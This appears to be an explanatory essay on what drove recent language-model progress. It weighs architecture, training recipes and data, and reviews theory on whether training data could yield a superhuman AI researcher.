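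The NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition that began in 2024, provides a better-documented record of recent progress. Contributors try to train a model of about 124 million weights to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight H100 processors. An analyst had Claude classify each record by its main type of improvement, and architecture contributed the most, ahead of optimizers and systems engineering. The architectural changes were modest, such as different activation functions or extra connections between layers, and every model is still a transformer.

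The competition also holds the data fixed, so architecture ranks first only among the changes the rules allow. From GPT-2 in 2019 to the records of 2026, training became about 30 times as efficient, improving 1.6-fold a year. Roughly accounting for better data and better use of data would raise the total to about 300-fold. The competition's founder has also cautioned that some of the tricks may work only in small models.

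Gundlach's curves imply nearly the same yearly rate, about 1.6-fold, for models of roughly this scale, compared with 2.1-fold at the largest scale of 2023. That fits the idea that algorithms have helped large models more than small ones. But the agreement on the yearly rate may be partly luck, because the speedrun suggests a 6.8-fold gain and the experiments suggest 2.9-fold for 2019 to 2023, the years both analyses cover.

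### Architecture as a way to use compute

Architecture may have mattered less for saving compute than for letting laboratories make good use of amounts of compute that older designs would have wasted. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer brought a 7.2-fold gain, with a range of 3.3 to 46, assuming that it lowers the loss by the same proportion at every scale. They noted that this estimate could be too low, because the transformer may also have made it easier to use more compute and so deserve some of the credit that their method gives to scale.

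A transformer can process all the tokens of a training text at once, while an LSTM reads them one step at a time, which would leave much of a large cluster idle during training. Operation counts don't capture this advantage because idle processors perform no operations. The original transformer had a similar weakness on long inputs. Its attention needed so much memory that processors did almost no useful work, until redesigned attention made such inputs practical.

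Changes like these can be hard to recognize in advance. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested several improvements on a small model. It found that those expected to need large amounts of compute, all of which directly affected the attention mechanism, did nothing or slightly hurt performance. A lab that relied on small trials might have rejected them.

This interaction also means that nobody can divide past progress cleanly between architecture and scale. In Gundlach's experiments, replacing the LSTM cut the compute needed by a factor of roughly 8 to 29, but at 2023 levels of compute the factor would be several hundred. Architecture's share therefore depends on the order in which the two are counted, and is larger if the extra compute comes first.

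The same interaction is why Davidson thinks a shortage of computing power could prevent an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the problem with a simple model. Forecasters commonly treat capability as A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute, so better algorithms always help. The alternative is

$$\text{capability} = \min(A, T) \times T$$

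If T is 100, raising A from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000, but raising A further does nothing until T grows. The paper offers this as an extreme case, not as a description of the real world.

Ho, too, doubts that scale-dependent algorithms explain all the progress. In his Epoch AI review, he notes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, and he thinks better data is the more likely explanation. If so, a company with a fixed amount of compute might still make rapid progress by building better RL environments, although the benefits of better data could also depend on scale.

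## How much past progress came from data

Better data could account for part of the factor of 6.5 that Gundlach and colleagues left unexplained, though co-author Alex Fogelson has stressed that they don't claim it must. Measuring data's contribution requires changing the text and the training recipe separately, as Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han did in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026).

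### Seven recipes and seven corpora

Patel and Han chose one open training recipe and one public corpus of training text for each year from 2019 to 2025. The first recipe is GPT-2's, and the last is OLMo-2's, the predecessor of Olmo 3. Between the two, researchers changed the optimizer, the activation functions, the weights' starting values and how the model encodes each token's position. The first corpus, OpenWebText, contains web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. The last, UltraFineWeb, contains text selected from a far larger web scrape by a classifier trained to predict which text would improve a model.

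The researchers trained models with different combinations of recipe and corpus at five compute budgets, from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ operations. For each combination and budget, they tried several model sizes and kept the one with the lowest loss on unseen text from the same corpus. They then tested these models on OLMES, a set of ten fairly easy, mostly multiple-choice benchmarks. Plotting the scores against compute showed how much less compute a newer recipe or corpus needed to match the 2019 one's score.

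They used test questions because loss can't rank corpora. A model trained on product listings may well have a lower loss on listings than a model trained on physics textbooks has on textbooks, because listings are repetitive, but that doesn't make it more capable. The lowest loss any model could reach also depends on the text, and Gundlach and colleagues cite estimates from 1.68 to 2.01 for two web corpora. Testing both models on a third text wouldn't help much, since the test would favor the model whose training corpus was more like that text.

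*LLMs on the Line* (Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues, 2025) used more than 6,000 saved versions of models to compare loss on ordinary text with loss on the correct answers to test questions. Models trained on the same corpus fell along almost the same curve, whether they were transformers or used the Mamba design, but changing the corpus moved the curve. Two models with equal loss on ordinary text can therefore perform quite differently on tests if their training data differed. Architecture has little effect on this relationship, though a better architecture can still reach a given point on the curve with less compute. The study didn't measure that saving.

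### A 12-fold gain and a 3.7-fold gain

At the largest budget, Patel and Han found that six years of better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12.0, and six years of better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. That is a yearly gain of 1.51-fold for data (range 1.45 to 1.57) and 1.24-fold for recipes (range 1.19 to 1.29).

The ranges cover one standard deviation either way, so the true values could easily lie outside them. Over six years, they compound to factors of 9 to 15 for data and 2.8 to 4.6 for recipes. Patel and Han think the real uncertainty about recipes is larger, because they tuned little besides the peak learning rate, and a recipe with poor settings looks worse than it is.

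The Pile, a corpus with 22 sources that include patents, legal opinions, medical papers and code, did much worse than the older OpenWebText. The questions in OLMES are mostly in ordinary English, so much of what a model learns from patents and code doesn't improve its score. The Pile might have beaten OpenWebText on a programming test. The 12-fold gain was therefore measured on one kind of question, and could be very different on other tests.

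### What happens when both improve

When Patel and Han measured the 2025 recipe and the 2025 corpus together, compute efficiency had improved 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold in six years. The range of 1.49 to 1.65 a year compounds to between 11-fold and 20-fold. Multiplying the two separate gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives 44-fold, which is well above that range.

Data's share of a 15-fold gain depends on which change gets credit first:

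| Credited first | Gain from data | Gain from recipe | Data's share, in logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | 12.0 | 1.25 | 92% |
| Recipe | 4.0 | 3.7 | 52% |

Counting data first attributes a 12-fold gain to it and only a further 25% to the new recipe. Counting the recipe first attributes a 3.7-fold gain to it and about a fourfold gain to data. Averaging the two orders, as Ho and colleagues did to divide progress between scale and algorithms, gives data 72% of the credit.

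This calculation is rough because it assumes that Patel and Han measured the gain from data using the 2019 recipe and the gain from recipes using the 2019 data, and it ignores the error in all three estimates. The low end of the range for the joint gain is 11, which is less than the central estimate for data alone. Still, under the central estimates, data accounts for at least half of the joint gain whether data or recipes are counted first. Those estimates don't support the simpler conclusion that data contributed about three times as much as recipes.

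Patel and Han also trained all 49 combinations of recipe and corpus at one budget. They found that adding one effect for the recipe and one for the corpus explained 88% of the variance in scores, and concluded that the two kinds of improvement are mostly independent. This finding looks hard to reconcile with the small joint gain.

But adding up points at one budget is different from multiplying savings in compute. In an invented example, the old recipe on old text scores 40, new text adds four points, a new recipe adds two, and both together add exactly six. To convert those six points into a compute saving, we cut the combined model's budget until its score falls back to 40. If the score drops by 3.6 points with every tenfold cut, the saving is 46-fold. If it drops by 5.1 points, the saving is only 15-fold, even though the gains at the full budget still add up exactly. Such a steep drop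 is plausible, because very small models may answer many questions no better than chance, whatever their recipe and data.

Noise could also explain part of the mismatch. Patel and Han repeated the runs behind their scaling curves at least three times, but trained each of the 49 combinations only once. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) also used OLMES, and they repeated their largest runs with different random seeds, which change the starting weights and the order of the text. For some corpora, the scores had a standard deviation of up to two percentage points on most tasks. An additive formula can also fit the 49 scores well overall but miss the one that matters most here, the score for the newest recipe on the newest text.

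### Would the result hold for larger models?

Training Olmo 3 took roughly 100,000 times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. Patel and Han suspect that careful filtering matters less for large models, which have the capacity to learn from mediocre text as well as good text. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a large model would have to train on the same pages dozens of times, and they think it would do better with a larger, less strictly filtered corpus.

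But their experiment leaves out nearly all the benefit of having more text. Under the Chinchilla rule, a run of 10¹⁹ operations needs about six billion tokens, and OpenWebText already has about nine billion. Training on 5.9 trillion tokens, as the Olmo team did, would have meant repeating OpenWebText about 650 times. At that scale, the later corpora would have a large advantage in quantity, even if filtering mattered less.

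Tests on small models also underestimate the value of recipes. Some changes, such as OLMo-2's extra normalization and Llama 3's memory-saving attention method, matter mainly in large models or with long inputs. Patel and Han think recipes contributed mainly by making it possible to use more compute, a benefit their multipliers don't capture.

Larger data experiments give some reason to think the gain doesn't disappear quickly. *DataComp-LM* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2024) fixed the training recipe at each model size and let researchers compete to assemble the best corpus. Its largest standard runs trained models with about seven billion weights and used 1,100 times the compute of Patel and Han's largest. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a claimed tenfold efficiency gain to *DataComp-LM*'s own corpus, but say most older web corpora were within a factor of three of one another.

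Li and colleagues emphasize slightly smaller gains. Their model scored 64% on a test of general knowledge, close to Llama 3 8B's 66%, with 6.6 times less compute. Another of their models beat Llama 2 7B by five percentage points with seven times less compute. Meta trained the Llama models with its own recipes, so data may not explain all of either difference.

Li and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison between their own corpus and FineWeb-Edu, both carefully filtered. A model trained on 140 billion tokens of their corpus scored 44.1 on CORE, a collection of 22 language tasks. A model of the same size trained on 280 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu scored 41.9. Even though both corpora were recent, the better data more than made up for halving the compute.

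Much of this improvement came from using software to extract and filter text from the same web. Extracting the text from web pages with a better program raised the CORE score of smaller models from 20.7 to about 24. Keeping only the 10% of documents that a simple classifier rated most similar to clear answers and explanations then helped further. The value of a source also depends on what else is in the corpus. Adding Wikipedia, books and other respected sources helped models trained on poorly filtered text but slightly hurt models trained on the best-filtered text.

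Ryan Greenblatt has pointed out that automated researchers could make this kind of progress by trial and error, training a small model on each version of a corpus and comparing the scores. Small trials seem to be a fair guide to results in larger models. Li and colleagues found that corpora's scores in small models correlated at 0.84 to 0.98 with their scores in models of seven billion weights. Magnusson and colleagues trained models on 25 corpora and found that results at 150 million weights predicted which of two corpora would do better at one billion weights about 80% of the time. Neither study shows that small trials also predict how much better one corpus will be than another.

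But filtering has a limit. Patel and Han note that most of their corpora are different selections from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Their experiment included no collections of AI-generated text or examples commissioned from experts, which matter much more as possible sources of new data.

### Other ways to divide the credit

Karpathy's nanochat, a small open program for training a chatbot, offers a rough check. It can train a model that matches GPT-2 on the CORE benchmark for about $73. OpenAI's original run, seven years earlier, cost about $43,000, roughly 600 times as much. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suggests that the reduction might break down into factors of six from cheaper hardware, five from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from engineering and eight from data.

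He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. By his guesses, data accounts for about 56% of the gain left after excluding hardware and engineering, measured on a log scale. That is near the bottom of the range from Patel and Han's experiment. Byrnes thinks data must have mattered a good deal because OpenAI gathered GPT-2's text from links on Reddit, whereas nanochat is trained on selected educational pages, and CORE tests reasoning and knowledge.

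Newer experiments test combinations of recipe changes more carefully but keep the data fixed. Sengupta (2026), in *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?*, switched five changes on and off in a model with about 51 million active weights, testing 16 combinations twice each. Mixture of experts lowered the loss most, followed by the Muon optimizer and a partial replacement for attention. The large gains mostly added up, with small interactions that recurred in the repeat runs. A gate on the output of attention lowered the loss when it was the only change but had no average effect across the combinations. Sengupta measured loss at a single budget, so his result, like Patel and Han's additive scores, doesn't show that savings in compute would multiply.

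*Physics of Language Models* (2026), which reports on 64 models of three sizes, found that differences between architectures can almost vanish in models with 1.3 billion weights trained on 100 billion tokens, even with careful tuning. The paper recommends comparing architectures on stronger data, because models then learn more skills within the same budget and the differences become easier to see. If so, a better architecture should look more valuable on better text. Patel and Han's joint gain suggests the opposite, since the new recipe adds only 25% once the text is new. The experiments differ in size and in what they count as a gain, so the results don't contradict each other, but the difference is a good reason to repeat Patel and Han's design with larger models. Theirs seems to be the only published experiment that combines each year's recipe with each year's data.

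### The missing experiment for later training

Patel and Han say the pace of pretraining improvement isn't the most important question for overall AI progress, because so many of the gains of the last two years came from RL. Nobody seems to have published a comparable experiment on RL or the other later stages of training, even though those stages matter most for building an AI researcher.

In a simple experiment, researchers could train copies of one pretrained model with every pairing of RL methods and environments from 2024, 2025 and 2026, using the same compute each time. But leading companies keep most of their methods and environments secret. In his Epoch AI review, Ho found too little public information about compute in these stages to estimate a reliable trend. Also, even with the same tasks and verifiers, a better RL method would soon be learning from better attempts, so part of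 the data would change with the algorithm.

Existing estimates combine the effects of data and methods. The review lists gains of 5- to 30-fold for individual improvements after pretraining, and about tenfold for early reasoning models on difficult science and mathematics questions. Developers of reasoning models needed both tasks with checkable answers and a method for learning from them. Ho also mentions a 2025 study in which better RL algorithms changed how steeply performance rose with compute. That is direct evidence that methods matter, but the evidence for data is indirect.

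### What companies pay for

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge cites the industry's effort to get better data as evidence for the claim in his title. Surge AI, one supplier of expert-written data, had revenue of over $1 billion, according to figures from August 2025.

Companies' spending on data shows that more data is worth buying, but not that data produced most past progress. A company can use a good training method in every later model without paying for it again, while each new skill may require a new set of expert examples. Data could therefore take up much of the budget even if methods had contributed more to progress. Patel and Han suggest comparing what companies spend on data with what they spend on compute and researchers. That comparison would be informative, but it would still measure what a little more of each is worth, not how much each has contributed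 in total.

Models have also improved without more training compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of GPT-5, which OpenAI probably trained with less compute than GPT-4.5 but does better on a range of tests, including PhD-level science questions. Better data may be the reason. But GPT-5 can also reason at length before it answers, so some of the gain may come from the way OpenAI trained it to reason and from the extra computation it uses on each question.

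A large dataset doesn't guarantee a better model. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some observers suspect that xAI lacked its competitors' algorithmic improvements. Its data may also have been of lower quality.

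### What copying a model can show

Distillation, which trains a small model on a larger model's outputs, produces some of the largest measured compute savings. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the performance of Google's language model BERT with 40% fewer weights and 3% of the training compute. Because distillation changes what the small model is trained on, better training data seems an obvious explanation for the savings.

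But the saving is so large partly because the calculation leaves out the compute used for the larger model. If a company uses 100 units of compute on a large teacher model and three on a smaller student, it has used 103 units in total, even though comparing the two training runs gives a 33-fold gain. Ho adds that some studies still find very fast progress after trying to exclude distilled models. Byrnes thinks distillation mainly explains a different trend, the roughly threefold yearly fall in the cost of running a model of a given quality.

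Patel's *The data black hole at the center of AI* also uses copying to explain why open models stay within about four months of the best closed ones. Ho accepts that distillation may have helped DeepSeek catch up with OpenAI's o1, but he also gives a simpler explanation. If software becomes ten times as efficient each year, as he guesses, it becomes more than twice as efficient in four months. A follower with half the leader's compute could then match the leader's model four months later without copying its answers, provided the follower shared in those efficiency gains.

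Some evidence suggests that followers share in this progress. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) compares small models with similar test scores and finds that the later ones needed about 50 times less compute. Progress shared across the industry and advantages specific to one company contributed about equally to this reduction. For the best models, the paper attributes most of the improvement to larger training runs, which a follower can also pay for. The paper doesn't separate data from algorithms, so the shared progress could include public datasets as well as published methods.

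Even successful copying wouldn't show where the leader's abilities came from. Suppose a company invents a better RL method, uses it to teach a model to debug training runs, and sells access to that model. A competitor could then collect the model's answers and teach its own model much of the same skill by ordinary fine-tuning. The competitor would need only data to copy a skill that originally came from a new algorithm.

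## Whether a sufficient data distribution exists in principle

No model yet has the skills of a superhuman AI researcher, so a company can't get the data for training one by copying a rival, and it isn't obvious that such data exists even in principle. Someone who thinks it does is making three claims:

- With some setting of its weights, a current architecture would do superhuman AI research.
- Training on some dataset would find that setting, or one as good.
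- People and today's AI systems could produce that dataset without already having a superhuman AI researcher.

Theorems about simplified models support the claims about weights and training. The claim about producing the data has much weaker support.

### What a transformer can compute

A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it performs the same number of rounds of calculation before producing its next token whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. This is a handicap when each step of a problem depends on the one before. Suppose it must work out the final order of five cups after a long list of moves. It could save layers by combining the moves in pairs, then combining the pairs, but even this takes more layers as the list grows.

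Without intermediate steps, a transformer can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that a circuit can solve with a fixed number of layers, where each gate checks whether a weighted sum of its inputs passes a threshold. If a widely believed conjecture is true, tracking the five cups is outside TC⁰.

The limit changes if the model may write intermediate tokens, a chain of thought, before it answers. It could write down the order of the cups after each move, and would then need only the latest order and the next move. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how much this helps for an input of *n* tokens:

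| Written steps | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC⁰ |
| About log *n* | Slightly more, but probably not whether a path connects two points in a network of one-way links |
| Proportional to *n* | Any problem that needs only a fixed number of states to track, such as the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of *n* | Exactly the problems in P, which a computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a power of *n* |

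In the proof, a transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, and writes one token for each of the machine's steps. This transformer differs a little from real ones. For example, its attention averages equally over the tokens it selects, and its numbers become more precise as the text gets longer.

So if a reasonably fast program could do AI research better than any person, a transformer with the right weights could reproduce its work in writing. But the theorem doesn't guarantee that the transformer would be fast or cheap to run, and a superhuman AI researcher must be both. A calculation of a billion machine steps would take a billion tokens, or almost four months at 100 tokens a second, while an ordinary processor might finish it in seconds. This limit probably matters little for AI research, because in practice the model would write a program and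 run it. The number of weights could matter more, because the proof builds a separate transformer for each program, and a program that contained everything a top researcher knows might need more weights than any current model has.

### Learning from the steps

Training may fail to find the right weights even if they exist. But Malach (2023), in *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners*, showed that with the right data, even a very simple model can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. The model is a linear predictor, which scores each possible next token with a weighted sum of the earlier tokens and picks the one with the highest score. The data needs to include intermediate steps, because without them such a model can't learn to tell whether exactly one of two bits is a 1.

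We can rewrite any efficient program as a circuit of threshold gates. Each training example then lists the input, the output of every gate in order, and the answer. Each gate's output is a simple function of earlier tokens, so a linear predictor can learn it by standard methods. To keep the probability of an error anywhere in a chain of *T* tokens to at most ε, it is enough for each token's predictor to be wrong with probability at most ε/*T*. For a 1,000-token chain with a 1% chance of error overall, that is one mistake in 100,000 predictions.

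Malach also trained a network with 775 million weights and no attention layers to multiply four-digit numbers. It trained on 100 million examples that spelled out the steps of long multiplication, far more than the few pages of exercises schools use to teach the procedure. The network got 96.9% of unseen problems exactly right. In published tests, GPT-4 got 5.3%, though OpenAI hadn't trained it specially for this.

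The theorem makes it easy to accept that current architectures suffice in principle, because even a linear model would suffice by the same reasoning. It therefore gives no reason to prefer a transformer. Building an AI researcher from a linear model would be impractical, because the training data would have to spell out every small step.

### Odd or even

A small example shows how much the steps matter. The parity of a string of bits is odd if the string contains an odd number of ones and even otherwise. Training data could give only the answer, such as "1101, odd", or it could also give the running result after each bit:

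| Bit | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Result so far | odd | even | even | odd |

Parity, whether the number of 1s in a set of bits is even or odd, is very hard for a neural network to learn from answers alone. Gradient descent relies on small changes that lower the loss, but almost no small change does so here, because even knowing 49 of 50 random bits gives only a 50% chance of guessing their parity. Older theory showed only that any given training method must fail on some parity problem, perhaps one that counts an unusual subset of the bits. Shoshani and Shamir (2025) proved in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* that a simple kind of network trained by a noisy form of gradient descent fails on every parity problem above a certain size, including the one that counts all the bits.

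The running results turn this into 50 easy problems. At each bit, the model needs only the previous result and the new bit, which have just four combinations to learn. *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* (Kim and Suzuki, 2024) proves that a one-layer transformer can then learn the task in a single weight update, even if the parity depends on an unknown subset of the bits.

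Parity is in TC⁰, and a shallow transformer with well-chosen weights can compute it in one pass. But *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) reports that small transformers trained on the answers fail to fit even their training examples, so the failure comes from training rather than from a lack of capacity.

Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained transformers to compute the parity of 50-bit strings. Some training examples showed the running results, and the rest gave only the answer. When three quarters of the examples showed the steps, the model soon answered every test string correctly. When only a quarter did, the model was still no better than chance after more than ten million examples. The architecture and task were the same, so the data determined whether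 the model learned parity.

The dividing line was about one third, and a short calculation explains why. Let *p* be the share of examples with steps. The model can only guess the answers in the other examples, so half of its guesses match the first running result. Once it has written that result, it gives a weight of *p* to continuing and (1 − *p*)/2 to stopping. A model that always picks the most probable token therefore stops too early whenever

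$$\frac{1-p}{2} > p, \qquad \text{or} \qquad p < \frac{1}{3}$$

RL fixed this almost immediately. If the model trains only on its correct attempts, each round doubles the odds that it writes out the steps, because attempts with steps are always correct and bare guesses are correct half the time. If 25% of attempts include the steps at first, 40% do after one round, which is already enough. Starting from 1% would take about six rounds, and starting from zero, the share would stay at zero.

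Parity also partly supports the view that AI needs a new learning algorithm. As Kim and Suzuki note, Gaussian elimination, which solves simultaneous equations, learns parity efficiently from answers alone. Each example gives one equation about which bits count, so slightly more than 50 examples are usually enough to solve a 50-bit problem. The answers therefore contain enough information, but gradient descent can't extract it. Gaussian elimination succeeds because someone who knew the answer was a parity chose it, and it would be useless on most other problems.

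### How much of the work the data must show

Malach defines the length complexity of a family of functions as the smallest number of intermediate tokens with which some predictor of a given kind can compute each function in the family. A more powerful predictor can use fewer tokens, but it may be much harder to train.

Suppose a parity depends on all 64 bits of a string, but the model isn't told this. If each written step combines two earlier values, the chain needs 63 steps, and the first step could use any of 2,016 pairs of bits. If each step combines eight values, the chain needs nine steps, but the first step could use any of about 4.4 billion groups of bits. Leaving out steps therefore shortens the examples but makes the rule far harder to find.

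Published papers have a similar problem because they leave out most of the research process. A detailed record would break the work into smaller steps, but it would still miss any steps the researcher doesn't notice.

### Finding steps that nobody has written

The parity data was easy to make because the people who made it knew how to compute parity. Malach's proof also depends on having a solution already, because his dataset comes from a model that computes the target function. Data made this way for a superhuman AI researcher would be the written work of a superhuman AI researcher. Malach acknowledges that acquiring such long chains of reasoning "might be costly, or even impossible".

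Sometimes, though, a model can discover the steps without being shown them. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) studies a puzzle in which arrows link points into two separate chains. The model gets a starting point and must name the last point in its chain. RL rewarded only the final answer, yet a one-layer transformer learned to follow the arrows one at a time. It succeeded only if enough training puzzles started near the end of a chain, where a lucky guess is likely. Without these easy puzzles, learning long chains would take an impractical amount of training.

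A model can also extend a skill by training on its own solutions. *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) reports on a toy task in which a model applies a series of simple operations. Starting from correct answers to problems of length five, the model reached near-perfect accuracy on problems of length 160 after several rounds of self-training.

AI research has plenty of easy problems, such as finding a bug with a single cause or speeding up a tiny network. In both toy tasks, however, solving a long problem takes the same step as solving a short one, repeated more times. Debugging may work this way, but choosing a research direction for the next two years doesn't look like a long series of small bug fixes.

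### Averaging out people's mistakes

A model that imitates people can outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers to predict the next move in human chess games from the website Lichess, limiting each model's training data to games by players up to a certain rating. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500.

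This happened only at a low temperature, the setting that makes a model favor its most probable choices. Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the rest make various mistakes, with no more than 15% making the same one. A model that copies these proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, but one that always picks the most popular move finds it every time. Low temperature thus works like a majority vote. In the experiment, most of the improvement came from a few positions where favoring the most probable move avoided serious blunders.

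A vote doesn't help if people make the same mistake. If 45% of players in the example chose the same bad move, the low-temperature model would always choose it too. The third model, trained on players rated up to 1500, did no better than the best players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues think this is because those players' choices were less varied. They also caution that removing errors isn't evidence that a model can find solutions no human expert could.

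Routine AI research probably meets the conditions for this kind of improvement. Thousands of people have chosen learning rates and diagnosed failed runs, and their mistakes differ. Major decisions are rarer, and researchers who read the same papers tend to make the same mistakes. Before DeepMind's Chinchilla paper appeared in 2022, most of them would probably have voted for the older advice to use most extra compute for larger models.

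Imitation can also combine people's strengths. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes models that draw on whichever expert knows a subject best, or that combine several experts' knowledge to answer a new question. This would help in AI research, where few people are expert in all three of optimizers, data filtering and chip programming. The framework doesn't cover discovering skills that none of the experts has.

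### Search and self-play

DeepMind's AlphaZero did discover such skills, because it didn't imitate people. Given a game position, its network suggests promising moves and estimates who will win. A search program then uses these suggestions to explore what might follow and usually finds a better move than the network's first choice. AlphaZero plays games against itself this way. Training then adjusts the network to match the moves the search selected and to predict who won, which makes the next search stronger.

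According to *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017), AlphaZero started from random play, knowing only the rules, and reached a superhuman level in chess, Go and shogi (a Japanese relative of chess) within 24 hours. Its self-play data was better than any human record, so Davidson's human-quality ceiling didn't apply. AlphaZero shows that people without superhuman skill can set up a process that produces superhuman data.

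The process depends on features that board games have and AI research mostly lacks. In a board game, a program can work out the exact result of any move with very little computation, whereas an AI researcher has to run an experiment. A thousand five-minute training runs would take one machine about three and a half days, but a thousand runs as long as Olmo 3's would occupy the whole cluster used to train it for about 153 years.

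Instead of running large experiments, a model could learn to predict their results and search for the ideas with the best predicted results. But this search would tend to find ideas whose value the model overestimates, and only real experiments could correct those errors.

In self-play, the opponent is also always about as strong as the player, so the player regularly wins and loses and can keep learning from both. A laboratory can imitate this by making its tasks harder as the model improves, such as by requiring a lower loss within the same time. But no rules define a win when deciding which questions are worth asking, and no theorem shows that research taste learned on small tasks would carry over to that decision.

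### What the theorems leave open

The theorems don't establish how many examples a model would need to learn AI research. *A Theory of Learning with Autoregressive Chain of Thought* (Joshi, Vardi and colleagues, 2025) improved on Malach's result by having the model use the same rule at every step, so the number of examples it needs doesn't depend on the length of the chain. That is encouraging for long research projects, but the number still depends on how complex the rule is, and nobody knows how complex the rule behind good research would be.

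*Optimal Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought Learning via Bagging* (2026) continues this work under a strict standard, in which one wrong token makes the whole answer wrong. Like Malach's theorem, it assumes that some rule the model could learn reproduces every example exactly. But real research records contain mistakes and abandoned plans, and different people would take different steps from the same starting point. In parity experiments for *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026), a transformer needed more data and training roughly in proportion to the number of people ("thinkers") whose methods were mixed in the data.

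There is also a gap between what a transformer can represent and what training finds. Altabaa and colleagues compared seven theories of what transformers can do with the performance of trained models. The models usually struggled with tasks that a theory implied were hard, but they also struggled with many that should have been easy. A proof that a task is easy often relies on weights chosen by hand, which training may never reach. Large pretrained models also behaved differently from small ones trained from scratch, so a small transformer's failure on a toy task doesn't mean that a leading model would fail.

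A model may also learn the steps and still fail on longer problems. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) analyzed models trained on chains up to a certain length and tested on longer ones. With a fixed set of symbols and the usual position encodings, these models can be expected to succeed reliably only on problems in TC⁰, so they lose the extra power that Merrill and Sabharwal found. The researchers restored it by changing how the data records the steps. They used special tokens to label each place in the model's working memory, and had the model write down each change to a value instead of repeating the value. A better format for the same steps can therefore make a large difference, though these proofs also describe an idealized kind of training.

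Discoveries that nobody has made are the hardest case. Some possible text would teach a model the successor to the transformer, but countless other possible texts would teach it something useless. A program can check a mathematical proof even if no person could have found it, but the only comparable check in AI research is an experiment. The data a company can produce therefore depends on which ideas it can afford to test.

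## How much data models need, and how far they generalise from it

A company that can afford only a few experiments needs a sample-efficient model, one that learns a lot from each experiment. Generalization, or success on tasks that differ from those in training, matters just as much, because a model that generalizes well can do research tasks that nobody has made training data for. Current models look much worse than people at both, but the size of the gap depends on how it is measured.

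### Two hundred million words

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel assumes that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. With 16 waking hours a day, that comes to 210 million words by the age of 18, close to the 200 million he gives. He puts the training data of leading models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens would be 50,000 times what a person gets:

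$$\frac{10^{13}}{2 \times 10^{8}} = 50{,}000$$

A hundred trillion would be 500,000 times as much. Tokens are usually a little shorter than words, but that hardly matters at this scale.

Models also need more data than people do to learn practical skills. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel reckons that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data for their self-driving cars, even if the teenager's previous 16 years count as training.

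A common objection is that evolution did the equivalent of pretraining, so people don't start from nothing. Patel replies that the genome, which he puts at three gigabytes, is too small to hold what a network learns, since the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. At two bits for each of its three billion base pairs, the genome actually holds less than one gigabyte, which helps his argument. He thinks evolution supplied something closer to the settings and goals of the learning process, and that the brain forms its connections during a person's lifetime.

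His reply shows that evolution can't have stored the knowledge, but a small hint can still greatly reduce the data a learner needs. In the 50-bit parity problem, for example, a learner told what kind of rule to look for needs only slightly more than 50 examples, and that hint fits in one sentence. Evolution may have given people many such hints about objects, causes and other people.

Adults also bring prior knowledge to each new task. In 2018, Dubey and colleagues redrew a simple video game so that players could no longer recognize ladders, enemies and other objects. Players took over 20 minutes to finish this version, compared with under two minutes for the original. Comparing a new driver with a network that starts from random weights therefore exaggerates the difference between their learning methods.

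### What the senses add

Patel's 200 million words leave out everything a person sees, hears and touches. He estimates that including this would bring the total to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. If a person takes in 10 billion to 100 billion tokens, a model trained on 10 trillion to 100 trillion has had between 100 and 10,000 times as much data.

When data is measured in bits, the gap reverses and a child receives more than a model. Koch and colleagues estimated in 2006 that the human retina sends the brain about ten million bits a second. That adds up to about 250 terabytes over the roughly 200 million seconds a child is awake before turning 12. Forty trillion tokens, stored at two bytes each, take up 80 terabytes. Much of what the eye sends is repetitive, because one moment looks much like the next, so neither figure measures how much there is to learn.

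Patel has a better reply, which doesn't depend on the unit. People who are born blind or deaf are as intelligent as anyone else, so people can't learn well just because they take in so many sights or sounds. Deaf people who communicate only by signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million words. But blind and deaf people still move around, handle things and see or feel what happens, so this doesn't show that a person could learn as well from text alone.

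### Learning from the input

A trained model can often use an unfamiliar programming library after reading the documentation once. Some people think the fair comparison is between such a model and an educated adult, since both can learn new things from a few examples.

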